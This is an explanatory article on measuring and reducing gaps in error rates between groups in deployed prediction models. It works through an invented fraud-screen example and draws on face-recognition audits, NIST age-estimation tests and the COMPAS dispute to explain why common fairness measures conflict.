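# Measuring and Reducing Differences in Error Rates Between Groups in Deployed Prediction Models

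## What it means for a model to be wrong more often about one group

Banks, hospitals, police forces and public agencies use prediction models to answer yes-or-no questions about people, such as whether an account is fraudulent, whether a chest X-ray shows pneumonia, or whether two photographs show the same face. All these models make mistakes, and a model that is right about most people can still be wrong far more often about people from one country, ethnic group, sex or age band than about others.

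A sensitive group is a set of people who share a trait and for whom worse treatment by the model would be a concern. An error-rate gap is the difference or ratio between two groups' rates of the same kind of error. The kind must match because a yes-or-no prediction can be wrong in two ways that harm different people.

### The four outcomes of a prediction

In an invented example, a payments company runs one fraud screen in two countries. Country A has 10,000 accounts, of which 1,000 are fraudulent, and the screen flags 800 of the fraudulent accounts and 450 honest ones. Country B has 1,000 accounts, of which 200 are fraudulent, and the screen flags 140 of the fraudulent accounts and 80 honest ones. The example assumes for now that the company knows whether each account is fraudulent, which in practice it rarely does.

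Each account falls into one of four cells. Statisticians call the table a confusion matrix.

| | Account is fraudulent | Account is honest |
|---|---|---|
| Screen flags it | True positive (A: 800, B: 140) | False positive (A: 450, B: 80) |
| Screen does not flag it | False negative (A: 200, B: 60) | True negative (A: 8,550, B: 720) |

"Positive" means only that the model's output was "yes". That result is bad for an account holder whose money the company may then freeze, but good for a job applicant whom a hiring model recommends. It helps to check which output counts as "yes" before reading any table of error rates.

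### From counts to rates

An honest customer is more likely to be flagged in country B than in country A, even though the screen flags only 80 honest customers in B and 450 in A. The comparison requires dividing each count by the number of people who could have had that outcome, which here is the number of honest customers in each country.

| Measure | Formula | Country A | Country B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
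| Base rate | frauds ÷ all accounts | 10% | 20% | 10.9% |
| False positive rate | honest accounts flagged ÷ all honest accounts | 450 ÷ 9,000 = 5% | 80 ÷ 800 = 10% | 5.4% |
| False negative rate | frauds missed ÷ all frauds | 200 ÷ 1,000 = 20% | 60 ÷ 200 = 30% | 21.7% |
| True positive rate | frauds flagged ÷ all frauds | 800 ÷ 1,000 = 80% | 140 ÷ 200 = 70% | 78.3% |
| Precision | frauds flagged ÷ all flags | 800 ÷ 1,250 = 64.0% | 140 ÷ 220 = 63.6% | 63.9% |
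| Accuracy | correct answers ÷ all accounts | 9,350 ÷ 10,000 = 93.5% | 860 ÷ 1,000 = 86.0% | 92.8% |

The false positive rate is 10 per cent in country B and 5 per cent in country A, an error-rate gap of 5 percentage points, or a ratio of 2. An honest customer in country B is therefore twice as likely to lose the use of an account as one in country A. The model also misses fraud more often in country B. The true positive rate and the false negative rate always add up to 100 per cent, so each can be calculated from the other.

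Precision is almost identical in the two countries. An investigator who works through the flags finds that about 64 in every 100 are real frauds, wherever the account is, and has no reason to suspect a problem. The base rate explains how this can happen:

precision = (base rate × true positive rate) ÷ (base rate × true positive rate + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate)

For every 100 accounts in country A, the model correctly flags 8 as fraud and wrongly flags 4.5, so 8 ÷ (8 + 4.5), or 64%, of its flags are correct. In country B, the share is 14 ÷ (14 + 8), or about 64%. The shares are nearly equal because country B has both more false alarms and more fraud to find.

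The overall accuracy of 92.8 per cent gives country A ten times the weight of country B. If the screen did no better than a coin toss in country B, overall accuracy would still be 89.5 per cent. Overall accuracy also makes the screen look better than it is, because most accounts are honest and a screen that never flagged anyone would score 89.1 per cent.

Accuracy is also awkward for comparing groups, because it mixes the model's error rates with the base rate:

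accuracy = base rate × true positive rate + (1 − base rate) × (1 − false positive rate)

If the screen had the same error rates in country B as in country A, and country B kept its own base rate of fraud, the screen's accuracy there would be 92.0 per cent. Of the 7.5-point difference in accuracy between the two countries, 1.5 points are therefore due to country B's higher base rate and 6 to the screen's higher error rates there.

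### Scores, thresholds and calibration

Most models produce a score, often a probability, and someone chooses a decision threshold above which the score counts as a flag. In a spam filter example from Google's teaching page *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, one email scores 0.99 and another 0.51. With a threshold of 0.5, both go to the spam folder, and with a threshold of 0.95, only the first does. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives, and lowering it does the opposite. The right threshold depends on which kind of error does more harm, and that can't be determined from the training data.

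A model is calibrated when its scores match observed rates, so that about 30 per cent of accounts with a score of 30 per cent turn out to be fraudulent. A model can be calibrated in the population as a whole but not in one group, so it is worth checking each group separately. Calibration in every group does not guarantee equal error rates. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) analyses an ideal model whose scores are the true probabilities given all the available data, including group membership. This model is calibrated in every group, but its true and false positive rates generally differ between groups whose circumstances differ. An error-rate gap therefore needs an explanation, but it does not by itself prove that the model is badly built.

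One common explanation for a difference in error rates is that both groups share a threshold. Suppose a fraud model scores every account in one country 10 points higher than a comparable account in another. This doesn't change the order of accounts within either country, so the model ranks frauds above honest accounts equally well in both. But honest accounts that would have scored 45 per cent now score 55, and with a threshold of 50 the screen flags them.

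In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) tested 117 models that read chest X-rays, each with one threshold for all patients, at two hospitals that record race. At one hospital, 107 of the models had a statistically significant race gap in false positives, with a median of 12 more per 100 X-rays without the finding. At the other, 54 models did, with a median of 6. No model had a significant race gap at either hospital in how well it ranked X-rays, measured as the chance that a randomly chosen X-ray with the finding scores higher than one without it. This does not prove that the models ranked X-rays equally well for every group. However, the group with the fewest false positives also tended to have the fewest true positives, as one would expect if that group's scores were lower overall.

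The fraud screen, by contrast, is worse at telling fraud from honest use in country B. Its false positive rate is higher there than in country A and its true positive rate is lower, and a shift in scores cannot produce both. If the company lowered the threshold in country B until the screen caught 80 per cent of frauds, it would flag at least 10 per cent of honest accounts. If it raised the threshold until the false positive rate fell to 5 per cent, it would catch at most 70 per cent of frauds. No threshold in country B can therefore match country A on both rates.

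### Gaps in errors and gaps in selection

An error-rate gap is different from a gap in selection rates, though people often confuse the two. The selection rate is the share of a group that the model flags, rightly or wrongly. The fraud screen's selection rate is 12.5 per cent in country A (1,250 of 10,000) and 22 per cent in country B (220 of 1,000).

Those two figures don't measure mistakes. A perfect screen would flag every fraudulent account and no others, which would be 10 per cent of accounts in country A and 20 per cent in country B. It would make no mistakes, but its selection gap would be slightly larger than the real screen's.

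Equal selection rates can also conceal unequal errors. Suppose the company capped flags in country B at 12.5 per cent, or 125 accounts, to match country A. Even if all 125 were fraudulent, the screen would catch only 62.5 per cent of country B's 200 frauds, against 80 per cent in country A. *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026), on automated machine learning in human resources, lists this as the weakness of the selection rate, which ignores the true outcome and so masks disparities in error. *Measuring What Matters* (2025), which connects evaluation measures to the hazards they signal, also treats a group receiving fewer beneficial outcomes as a separate hazard from errors falling disproportionately on it.

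Selection gaps are still worth checking because anyone with the list of flags can compute them, without knowing which accounts were really fraudulent. And if the company's fraud records come from investigators who looked harder at one country, error rates calculated from those records will also be biased, and the selection rates may be more trustworthy.

### How the subject arose

Comparing error rates between groups is an older practice than machine learning. After the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, researchers began to ask whether admission and hiring tests were unfair to Black candidates. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) traces the research that followed. T. Anne Cleary defined a test as biased if its predictions were consistently too high or too low for some subgroup. Thorndike and others objected that her definition ignored the different false positive and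 false negative rates that arise when base rates differ. In 1973 Nancy Cole proposed that a fair test should have the same true positive rate in every group. Three years later Petersen and Novick considered requiring both equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates, now known as equalized odds. Work then nearly stopped, with several competing definitions and no agreed way to choose between them.

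Interest returned in the 2010s, partly because of a 2016 dispute over COMPAS, a score that US courts use to predict reoffending, and partly because of *Gender Shades*, an audit of commercial face software. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three products that guess a person's gender from a photograph. Existing test sets were of little use for the audit because about 80 per cent of the people in one and 86 per cent in another had lighter skin. So they assembled their own from the official portraits of 1,270 parliamentarians in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. The table gives the share of faces that each product got wrong in spring 2017.

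| Product | All faces | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Darker-skinned women made up 21.3 per cent of the faces but accounted for at least 61 per cent of the errors. A buyer who saw only the first column could not have known this. Breaking the results down by only sex or only skin type would have shown a gap but understated it.

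Portraits from some African parliaments were of poorer quality, which could have contributed to the gap, so Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the comparison on the South African portraits alone. These were consistent in quality and included both lighter and darker faces. Microsoft's product misclassified 23.8 per cent of the darker-skinned women in this set and no one else. Photo quality is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, though the result does not show which feature of the faces caused the errors. Buolamwini and Gebru could not test other thresholds because the vendors did not let customers change them.

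These figures are now out of date. According to the Algorithmic Justice League's *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades*, IBM no longer makes face recognition or analysis software, and Microsoft announced that it would stop classifying faces by gender. Other uses of face software continue, including searches by UK police, and the practice of reporting errors by group has spread well beyond face software.

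### The order of the work

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the central part of the US standards agency's voluntary guidance on AI risk, groups actions under four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) and says that these actions are not necessarily ordered steps. However, a fixed order helps when measuring and reducing error-rate gaps, because each step depends on decisions made in the one before.

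1. **Choose** the groups to compare and the errors that matter. For the fraud screen the company might compare the two countries on false positives, since a false positive locks an honest customer out of an account.
2. **Measure** the error rates in each group, along with their uncertainty. Country B's rate of 10 per cent rests on 800 honest accounts and country A's 5 per cent on 9,000, so the figure for country B is much less certain.
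3. **Judge** whether the gap is acceptable. The company should compare it with a tolerance band, a range that it fixed before the test. Repair is only one possible response: *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?* (2026) also lists continued monitoring, collecting more data and doing nothing for now. When its framework took the strength of the statistical evidence into account on standard fairness benchmarks, many gaps that would have triggered a repair called for monitoring or more data instead.
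4. **Diagnose** the cause. A badly placed threshold, too few training examples from country B and wrong fraud labels can all produce a gap, and each needs a different remedy. The test data can be at fault too. As Pfohl and colleagues warn, if the data misrepresent the people on whom the model will be used, a comparison of groups may be invalid unless the analyst can state how the distortion arose.
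5. **Fix** the gap by changing the data, the training or the threshold, then measure both groups again. A change that helps country B may do so only by making the screen worse in country A.
6. **Monitor** the gap for as long as the model is in use. Fraudsters change their methods and the company gains new customers, so a gap that was small at launch can widen without any change to the model.

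## Choosing the groups and the errors to compare

The company measured the gap in its fraud screen by comparing countries rather than, say, men and women, and by looking first at false positives. Other choices would give different gaps from the same 11,000 accounts. The company should choose the groups and errors before the test, because anyone who tries enough of them afterwards can find a gap or avoid finding one.

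### What "country" means

A person's country can mean their country of birth, citizenship, residence or internet connection. A woman born in Ghana may hold a British passport, live in Germany and log in through her employer's server in the Netherlands, so each definition puts her in a different group.

The definition of a group can change the result. The fraud screen wrongly flags 80 of the 800 honest accounts held by residents of country B. Suppose that 200 of these residents were born abroad and that they hold 50 of the 80 wrongly flagged accounts. Their false positive rate is 25 per cent, while the rate for the 600 born in country B is 5 per cent, the same as for customers in country A. If the company grouped customers by residence, it would conclude that the screen works badly in country B. Grouping them by birthplace would show that the screen works badly for immigrants there, which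 calls for a different remedy.

The right definition of a group depends on how the model could treat people differently. If a fraud model uses the location people connect from, it may penalise travellers, so the company should test by that location. If it uses names or identity documents, birthplace or nationality fits better. Residence is often the easiest to obtain, but that is a weak reason to rely on it alone.

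Customers in different countries may also differ in language, the age of their phones and the length of their credit records, so an apparent gap between countries may really be a gap between older and newer phones. Photo quality can likewise affect the gaps measured between groups. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, tested face recognition software for NIST. The software generally missed more matches for people born in Africa and the Caribbean when the pictures were taken hurriedly at border crossings. With good office portraits, it missed so few matches that differences between groups were hard to measure.

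Poor records can create a gap in measured error rates. For almost every algorithm in that study, false matches were most common between Somali faces. If the files had listed some Somalis under two identities, correct matches would have counted as false ones. Grother and colleagues rejected this explanation, partly because false matches were also common between Somali and Ethiopian faces, and a person listed twice would be unlikely to be listed under both countries.

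### NIST's use of country of birth

NIST runs its tests on photographs from US government files. In the 2019 study, only the police mugshots had race recorded. The immigration and visa photographs had country of birth, which NIST used to approximate ethnicity. It used only 24 countries, across seven regions, that had seen relatively little long-distance immigration.

The current tables use fewer regions. For software that compares two photographs, NIST's *FRTE Demographics* reports false matches for 50 groups (five regions, five age groups and two sexes) but missed matches by region only. For software that searches a whole database, NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* describes eight groups (four regions and two sexes).

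Grouping people by country of birth reveals differences in error rates that grouping by skin tone would miss. Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2024) note in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation*, NIST's study of age-estimation software, that many face recognition algorithms make more false matches among people born in West Africa and in China, independently of skin tone. A test that sorted faces only into lighter and darker, as *Gender Shades* did, would put many Chinese and Polish faces in one group and could hide that gap. Birthplace also matters in its own right at a border, where officers see it in the passport.

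Grouping people by country of birth misses ethnic differences within a country. The Hausa make up about 30 per cent of Nigerians and the Yoruba and Igbo about 15 per cent each, but NIST's files do not distinguish them. It also misses the children of migrants. NIST leaves out the United Kingdom, France and the United States because so many people there have ancestors from other continents. A Londoner with Nigerian parents belongs to none of the groups, so a British police force cannot use NIST's tables to find the error rates for British minorities. Recorded ethnicity is not always a better choice. US mugshots carry one of five race labels, but Hanaoka and colleagues decided not to use these labels because they are unreliable.

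In face matching, a false match involves two people, so the tester must decide which strangers to pair. In 2019, pairing people of the same age, sex and country produced over ten times as many false matches as pairing people at random. NIST now pairs people of the same sex, age group and region, which is closer to real use because an impostor would pick the passport of someone similar.

### Merging countries into regions

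A company with customers in 40 countries will have too few in some of them to measure error rates reliably. Merging countries gives larger samples, but it can hide the gap the test was meant to find. The 2019 study grouped Kenya, Ethiopia and Somalia as East Africa. Among men aged 35 to 50, one algorithm falsely matched about 0.4 pairs per 1,000 for Kenyans, 1.3 for Ethiopians and 6.8 for Somalis. The average of the three rates, 2.8, is seven times the Kenyan rate and less than half the Somali one.

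Countries belong in the same group when the model is likely to make similar errors in them. For a fraud screen, similar payment systems and kinds of fraud are better reasons to merge countries than a shared border. A leftover category such as "rest of the world" is the least useful, because its members may have nothing in common. Similarly, NIST declines to merge its regions into continents because people within a continent look too different.

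Region names can also mislead, because studies group countries differently. "South Asia" meant India, Pakistan, Iran and Iraq in the 2019 study, but in NIST's age-estimation tests it means India, Pakistan, Afghanistan, Bangladesh, Nepal and Myanmar. Vietnam and Thailand counted as East Asia in the 2019 study and count as South East Asia in the age-estimation tests. Anyone who merges countries into regions should publish the list of countries in each region with the results, keep it the same from one test to the next, and store each person's country so that a region can be split again if its results look suspicious.

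### Groups defined by two traits

Error rates can look unremarkable for each sex and each region but be high for one combination of the two. Hanaoka and colleagues tested six programs that estimate age from a photograph. A shop might use one to accept anyone who appears to be at least 25 and ask everyone else for identification. The table gives the share of 17-year-olds whom a program from the German company Dermalog judged to be 25 or older.

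| Region of birth | Girls | Boys | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern Europe | 31% | 4% | 17.5% |
| South Asia | 24% | 12% | 18% |
| South East Asia | 20% | 10% | 15% |
| East Asia | 14% | 7% | 10.5% |
| East Africa | 13% | 10% | 11.5% |
| West Africa | 7% | 9% | 8% |

Eastern Europe as a whole has an error rate similar to South Asia's, but it contains both the highest and the lowest rate of all twelve groups. Comparing by sex alone can also mislead, because the direction of the difference can change between regions. A program from Neurotechnology made this error for 12 per cent of girls and 6 per cent of boys from Eastern Europe, but for 64 per cent of girls and 84 per cent of boys from West Africa. Neurotechnology and Dermalog submitted these programs in 2023, and Dermalog has since replaced its own with newer versions.

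Every added trait makes the groups smaller. If the payments company divided country B's 800 honest customers by sex and five age bands, it would have ten groups of about 80, with about eight false flags in each. One or two extra flags in a group could then look like a gap in error rates. It makes sense to choose a few combinations in advance, based on earlier findings or complaints, and to treat an unexpected result in any other combination as a reason to collect more data.

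### Categories that suit one country

A list of groups made in one country may leave out the division that matters most in another. Mahamadou, Gichoya and Trotsyuk (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness Beyond Legally Protected Groups and When Group Labels Are Unknown*, give the examples of caste in South Asia, and of language and the urban-rural divide in Africa. US frameworks include none of these. Of the 73 studies of fairness in medical AI they reviewed, 49 compared people by sex and 47 by race or ethnicity, but only 7 by region or nationality.

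Even a familiar category such as race has no fixed definition. A survey of 60 fairness papers found 14 different ways of classifying race, none of which matched the US census. There is also evidence that small changes in such definitions can double the measured disparity. A company that works in several countries may therefore need a separate list of groups for each country, plus a few groups, such as age bands, that it can define the same way everywhere.

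Interviews are one way to find the missing groups. Mahamadou and colleagues interviewed patients, doctors and developers about three prediction tools at Stanford's hospitals, and asked whether any patients or clinicians were more likely than others to be harmed. The answers pointed to eleven groups, mostly defined by social circumstances or medical condition rather than the usual legal categories. The tools' error rates for these groups still need to be checked, because the interviews did not establish that they were higher.

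### From the harm to the error rate

Which error to compare depends on who bears the consequences of a mistake, how serious they are and whether anyone can reverse them. The table applies these criteria to four uses. It splits border matching in two because the same software can do opposite kinds of harm there.

| Use | False positive | False negative | Compare first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud check | An honest customer loses access to money | A fraud succeeds | False positive rate |
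| Disease screening | A healthy patient has a needless follow-up test | An ill patient goes untreated | False negative rate |
| Passport gate | An impostor enters | The gate rejects a genuine traveller | False negative rate |
| Border database search | Officers stop the wrong person | A wanted person passes | False positive rate |
| Age check for alcohol | A child buys alcohol | An adult has to show identification | False positive rate |

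**Fraud checks.** If a fraud check wrongly freezes an honest customer's account, the company can unfreeze it but can't undo a missed rent payment. When the check misses a fraud, the harm falls on the victim, who may live in a different country from the fraudster. False negative rates grouped by the fraudster's country therefore don't show which customers lose money, so the company should count those losses separately.

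**Disease screening.** A missed disease may progress until treatment no longer works, while a second test usually corrects a false alarm. But false alarms can far outnumber missed cases. One of the Stanford tools uses recordings of the heart's electrical activity to find patients who may have hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a thickening of the heart muscle that affects about 1 in 500 people. Among 10,000 patients, about 20 would have it. If the tool's false negative rate were 30 per cent and its false positive rate 5 per cent, it would miss 6 of them and send 499 people without the disease for a heart scan. If the follow-up were a biopsy instead, a gap between groups in false positives could matter as much as a gap in missed cases.

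The harms are reversed for another Stanford tool, which alerts doctors when a laboratory test is likely to show no change and so may not be worth ordering. A false positive could deprive a sick patient of a test.

**Border matching.** A passport gate compares the traveller with one photograph. If it rejects a genuine traveller (a false negative), they can usually try again or see an officer, so the harm is small, though it may recur on every trip. A false match harms the state's security more than it harms other travellers. Grother and colleagues add that impostors almost never appear at some controlled entrances, so only the false negative rate matters in practice there. In a search for visa fraud, a false match can lead to a false accusation, detention or deportation.

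The choice of error rate also affects how large the gap looks. In the 2019 tests, false positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates usually differed by a factor of less than 3. An agency that searched travellers against a database and published only its false negative rates would leave out the larger and more harmful gap.

Some police face searches use no threshold. The software returns a fixed number of the most similar faces, perhaps 50, whether or not the person is in the database. Its false positive rate is therefore 100 per cent for every group, so comparing that rate between groups is pointless. The error to measure is how often the investigators who review the list pick the wrong person.

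**Age checks.** An adult who looks too young can show identification, if they have any, but a child the software accepts is unlikely to report the mistake. The false positive rate, the share of children accepted, therefore matters most. Groups should be compared at the same age because the rate varies with age. In the 2024 NIST study, a program from the company ROC judged 2 per cent of 14-year-olds to be 25 or older, but 10 per cent of 17-year-olds. A group with more 17-year-olds in the sample would have a higher false positive rate even if the program's error rates at each age were the same for every group. For a chat room that admits only teenagers, the dangerous mistake is to judge an adult too young, so the rate of that error matters most.

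### When the prediction is a number

Some models predict a quantity, such as an age or a price, and not a yes or no. The usual measure is then the mean absolute error, calculated separately for each group:

mean absolute error = sum of the differences between predicted and true values, ignoring their signs ÷ number of people

If a program's age estimates for three people are off by 2, 3 and 1 years, its mean absolute error is 2 years. This measure ignores whether estimates are too high or too low, so a group whose ages the program overestimates by three years gets the same result as one whose ages it underestimates by three years. Children in the first group are more likely to pass an age check, so the average signed error is worth comparing as well.

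An average can also hide how often a program makes the large errors that cause harm. For boys aged 14 to 17 in the 2024 study, ROC's program was wrong by 4.2 years on average and one from Unissey by 3.4. But Unissey's program judged 10.7 per cent of these boys to be 25 or older, compared with 4.1 per cent for ROC's. Hanaoka and colleagues conclude that mean absolute error is the wrong measure for age checks. It suits uses in which every year of error matters about equally, such as estimating the ages of a cinema's audience.

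The software has improved since then. NIST still reports results for the same six regions, as in *innovatrics_003* (2026), its report card on the latest program from the Slovak company Innovatrics. That program's mean absolute error fell below 3.5 years for East African men and women, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*, a trade news report on the May 2026 results. The program also had low errors for men from East Asia, South East Asia and Eastern Europe.

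Error rates can be low in every group and still differ substantially between groups. In the same results, Entrust's Onfido program had a false negative rate of 6.0 per cent for women and 12.8 per cent for men. According to Biometric Update, these are the lowest and second-lowest rates in the NIST tests so far, but the program still wrongly judged men to be too young about twice as often as women.

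## Why the common measures of fairness conflict

The fraud screen's flags are right about 64 per cent of the time in both countries, yet it flags honest customers twice as often in country B. When base rates differ, almost no screen that makes mistakes can have the same precision, false positive rate and true positive rate in both groups.

### Chouldechova's identity

The conflict follows from counting flags. The frauds that the screen flags make up a share of all accounts equal to the base rate times the true positive rate. The honest accounts that it flags make up a share equal to one minus the base rate, times the false positive rate. Precision fixes the ratio between the two: at 64 per cent, there are 36 wrong flags for every 64 right ones. So

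(1 − base rate) × false positive rate = base rate × true positive rate × (1 − precision) ÷ precision

Dividing both sides by one minus the base rate gives the identity that Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used to explain a dispute about criminal risk scores:

false positive rate = [base rate ÷ (1 − base rate)] × [(1 − precision) ÷ precision] × true positive rate

For country A this is 1/9 × 36/64 × 0.8, or 5 per cent, and for country B it is 1/4 × 80/140 × 0.7, or 10 per cent. The identity holds for any yes-or-no decision, including one made by a person, because it uses only counts.

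The first factor is the odds of fraud, which are 1 to 9 in country A and 1 to 4 in country B, so 2.25 times as high in B. If precision is the same in both countries, the second factor is also the same, and the false positive rate divided by the true positive rate must be 2.25 times as high in B. The countries can then match on one error rate but not both, unless the screen never flags an honest account or never catches a fraud.

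Chouldechova lists the ways to give up one kind of equality and keep the others. The table shows the results of each for country B, with country A fixed at 64 per cent precision, an 80 per cent true positive rate and a 5 per cent false positive rate.

| What the company makes equal | Precision in B | True positive rate in B | False positive rate in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision and false positive rate | 64% | 36% | 5% |
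| Precision and true positive rate | 64% | 80% | 11.25% |
| Both error rates | 80% | 80% | 5% |

Chouldechova thinks that equal error rates may be the best choice in at least some cases, because keeping precision equal helps one set of people while harming another. In the first row, honest customers in country B get the same protection as those in country A, but the screen misses almost two thirds of the fraud there. With equal error rates, however, a flag in country B would be right 80 per cent of the time and a flag in country A only 64 per cent, so investigators would have a reason to take flags from B more seriously.

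### The same conflict for scores

Moving the threshold does not avoid the problem, because a similar conflict exists in the scores themselves. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, considered three conditions:

- The scores are calibrated in each group.
- People who have the condition get the same average score in each group.
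- People who do not have it get the same average score in each group.

They proved that a score can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly.

In the fraud example, let *x* be the average score of honest accounts and *y* the average score of fraudulent ones, and suppose both averages are the same in the two countries. Calibration means that the scores in each country add up to its number of frauds. In country A, 9,000*x* + 1,000*y* = 1,000, or 9*x* + *y* = 1. In country B, 800*x* + 200*y* = 200, or 4*x* + *y* = 1. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 5*x* = 0, so *x* = 0 and *y* = 1. Every honest account must therefore score 0 and every fraudulent one 100 per cent.

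If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be identical and have many solutions. One solution gives every account the base rate as its score, which meets all three conditions but is useless for finding fraud.

### The COMPAS dispute

This mathematics came out of an argument over COMPAS, a score that US courts use to predict reoffending. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported in *Machine Bias* that the score's errors were very different for black and white defendants. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the method. ProPublica obtained the scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and checked whether police arrested them for a new offence within two years. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, with 1 to 4 labelled "low", and ProPublica counted any score above 4 as a prediction of reoffending.

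| | Black defendants (3,696) | White defendants (2,454) |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (new arrest within two years) | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

Among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a higher-risk label. Among those who did reoffend, white defendants were much more likely than black defendants to have a low-risk label.

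The developer, Northpointe, now part of Equivant, analysed the same data and replied in Equivant's *Response to ProPublica* that it "unequivocally rejects" the conclusion of racial bias. It relied largely on precision, arguing that a higher-risk label meant about the same chance of a new arrest whatever the defendant's race. ProPublica answered that judges might see it that way, but that the score looks very different to defendants it wrongly classes as future criminals.

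Both sets of figures were right, and both count the same 805 black defendants, whom COMPAS labelled higher-risk but who had no new arrest. The developer divided that number by the 2,174 black defendants with the higher-risk label and got 37 per cent, while ProPublica divided it by the 1,795 black defendants without a new arrest and got 45 per cent. Chouldechova showed that when rearrest rates are 51 per cent for black defendants and 39 per cent for white defendants, there must be some gap in error rates at any threshold where precision is equal. To match white defendants on both precision and the false positive rate, COMPAS would have had to miss about 70 per cent of the black defendants who were arrested again.

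Critics also objected that ProPublica's threshold was too low, but the gap persists at a threshold of 7. It shrinks but remains when similar defendants are compared. Among people who did not reoffend, the odds of a higher-risk label were 2.6 times as high for black defendants as for white ones, and 1.7 times as high after Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, earlier offences and the seriousness of the charge.

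According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), ProPublica made a mistake in selecting defendants by screening date, which raised the overall rate of reoffending in its data from 36.2 to 45.1 per cent. This barely changes the false positive and false negative rates, the measures ProPublica preferred, because each is calculated only among people with the same outcome. Precision, the measure the developer preferred, changes more because it depends on the rate of reoffending. If the overall false positive and false negative rates stay as ProPublica reported them, correcting the rate of reoffending lowers precision for all defendants from 61 per cent to about 52.

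### The base-rate objection

By the end of 2016, ProPublica itself was reporting, in *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say*, that the disparity followed from the test's design. Defenders of such scores instead use the same mathematics to argue that if different base rates make the disparity unavoidable, it is not evidence of unfair treatment.

Their argument is strongest when a calibrated score and a single threshold apply to everyone. Suppose a simpler fraud model gives each account a score of either 5 or 55 per cent, and both scores are accurate in each country. The company flags every account that scores 55 per cent.

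| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts scoring 55% | 1,000 of 10,000 | 300 of 1,000 |
| Frauds among them | 550 | 165 |
| Honest accounts among them | 450 | 135 |
| Precision | 55% | 55% |
| False positive rate | 450 ÷ 9,000 = 5% | 135 ÷ 800 = 17% |
| True positive rate | 550 ÷ 1,000 = 55% | 165 ÷ 200 = 82.5% |

Honest customers in country B are more than three times as likely to lose access to their money as those in country A, even though the company treats equally risky accounts the same way. To close this gap using the same model, the company would have to leave some accounts in country B unfrozen while freezing equally risky ones in country A.

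Different base rates can produce error-rate gaps, so a gap alone doesn't prove that a model is bad, but they don't account for every gap. In the simpler model, as with COMPAS, the group with the higher base rate has more false positives and fewer false negatives, which is the usual pattern under a shared threshold. The company's actual screen makes more of both kinds of error in country B, which different base rates alone are unlikely to explain.

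A gap in error rates can do harm even when it is unavoidable. Chouldechova considered a policy that gives everyone with a high-risk label a longer sentence. Among people who would not reoffend, the average difference in sentence between two groups is then the extra time multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. If the label added a year, the COMPAS gap of 21 percentage points would mean that black defendants who would not reoffend received sentences about two and a half months longer, on average, than their white counterparts. Knowing that the scores are calibrated does not settle whether a court should accept this difference, because that is a question about punishment.

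Critics also reply that the recorded base rates may be wrong. COMPAS predicts reoffending, but the records show only arrests. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that US police cleared 46 per cent of violent crimes and 19.4 per cent of property crimes, so some defendants recorded as law-abiding probably did reoffend. If police miss a larger share of offenders in one group, that group's recorded base rate will be further below its true rate, and the records can show a difference between groups that does not exist. In the fraud example, both countries might have a true fraud rate of 20 per cent, but investigators might find every case in country B and only half of those in country A.

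That reply weakens the objection, but it also makes the measured gap less reliable. If half the fraudulent accounts in country A are recorded as honest, some of the screen's apparent false positives there are frauds it correctly caught.

### What work in 2026 adds

The early theorems show mainly that the measures cannot all be equal. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, worked out what the gaps must add up to. Their result applies to any score that is calibrated in the population as a whole, even if it is not calibrated in each group:

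weighted sum of the gaps = mean squared error × (group's share of people with the condition − its share of people without it)

The gaps on the left are the differences between groups in the average score of people with the condition, in the average score of people without it, and in what a given score means. The mean squared error is the average squared distance between the score and the outcome, which is counted as 1 or 0. Country B has 16.7 per cent of the frauds and 8.2 per cent of the honest accounts, so the last factor is 8.5 points. The right-hand side is zero in Kleinberg and colleagues' two exceptions. Otherwise, halving the mean squared error halves the total.

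Elzayn and Goldin also give a version for yes-or-no decisions. It adds the false omission rate, the share of unflagged accounts that are fraudulent, which the company has so far ignored. For the fraud screen, this rate is 2.3 per cent in country A (200 of 8,750) and 7.7 per cent in country B (60 of 780). The formula assigns about three quarters of the screen's total to the difference in false omission rates and about a quarter to the error rates. The near-equal precision that reassured the investigators is calculated only from flagged accounts, so it doesn't measure fraud in the accounts they never open.

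The total can be small even when the gaps are large, because gaps in opposite directions cancel. In country B, the screen flags honest customers too often and fraudsters not often enough. Both are failures, but in the total the second offsets almost half of the first.

In experiments on COMPAS and other standard datasets, Elzayn and Goldin found that methods for reducing one gap tended to widen another, and that the total of the gaps grew when accuracy fell. Models that predict a quantity, such as income, are less constrained. They constructed an imperfect model of this kind that is calibrated and balanced in both groups even though the groups' average outcomes differ.

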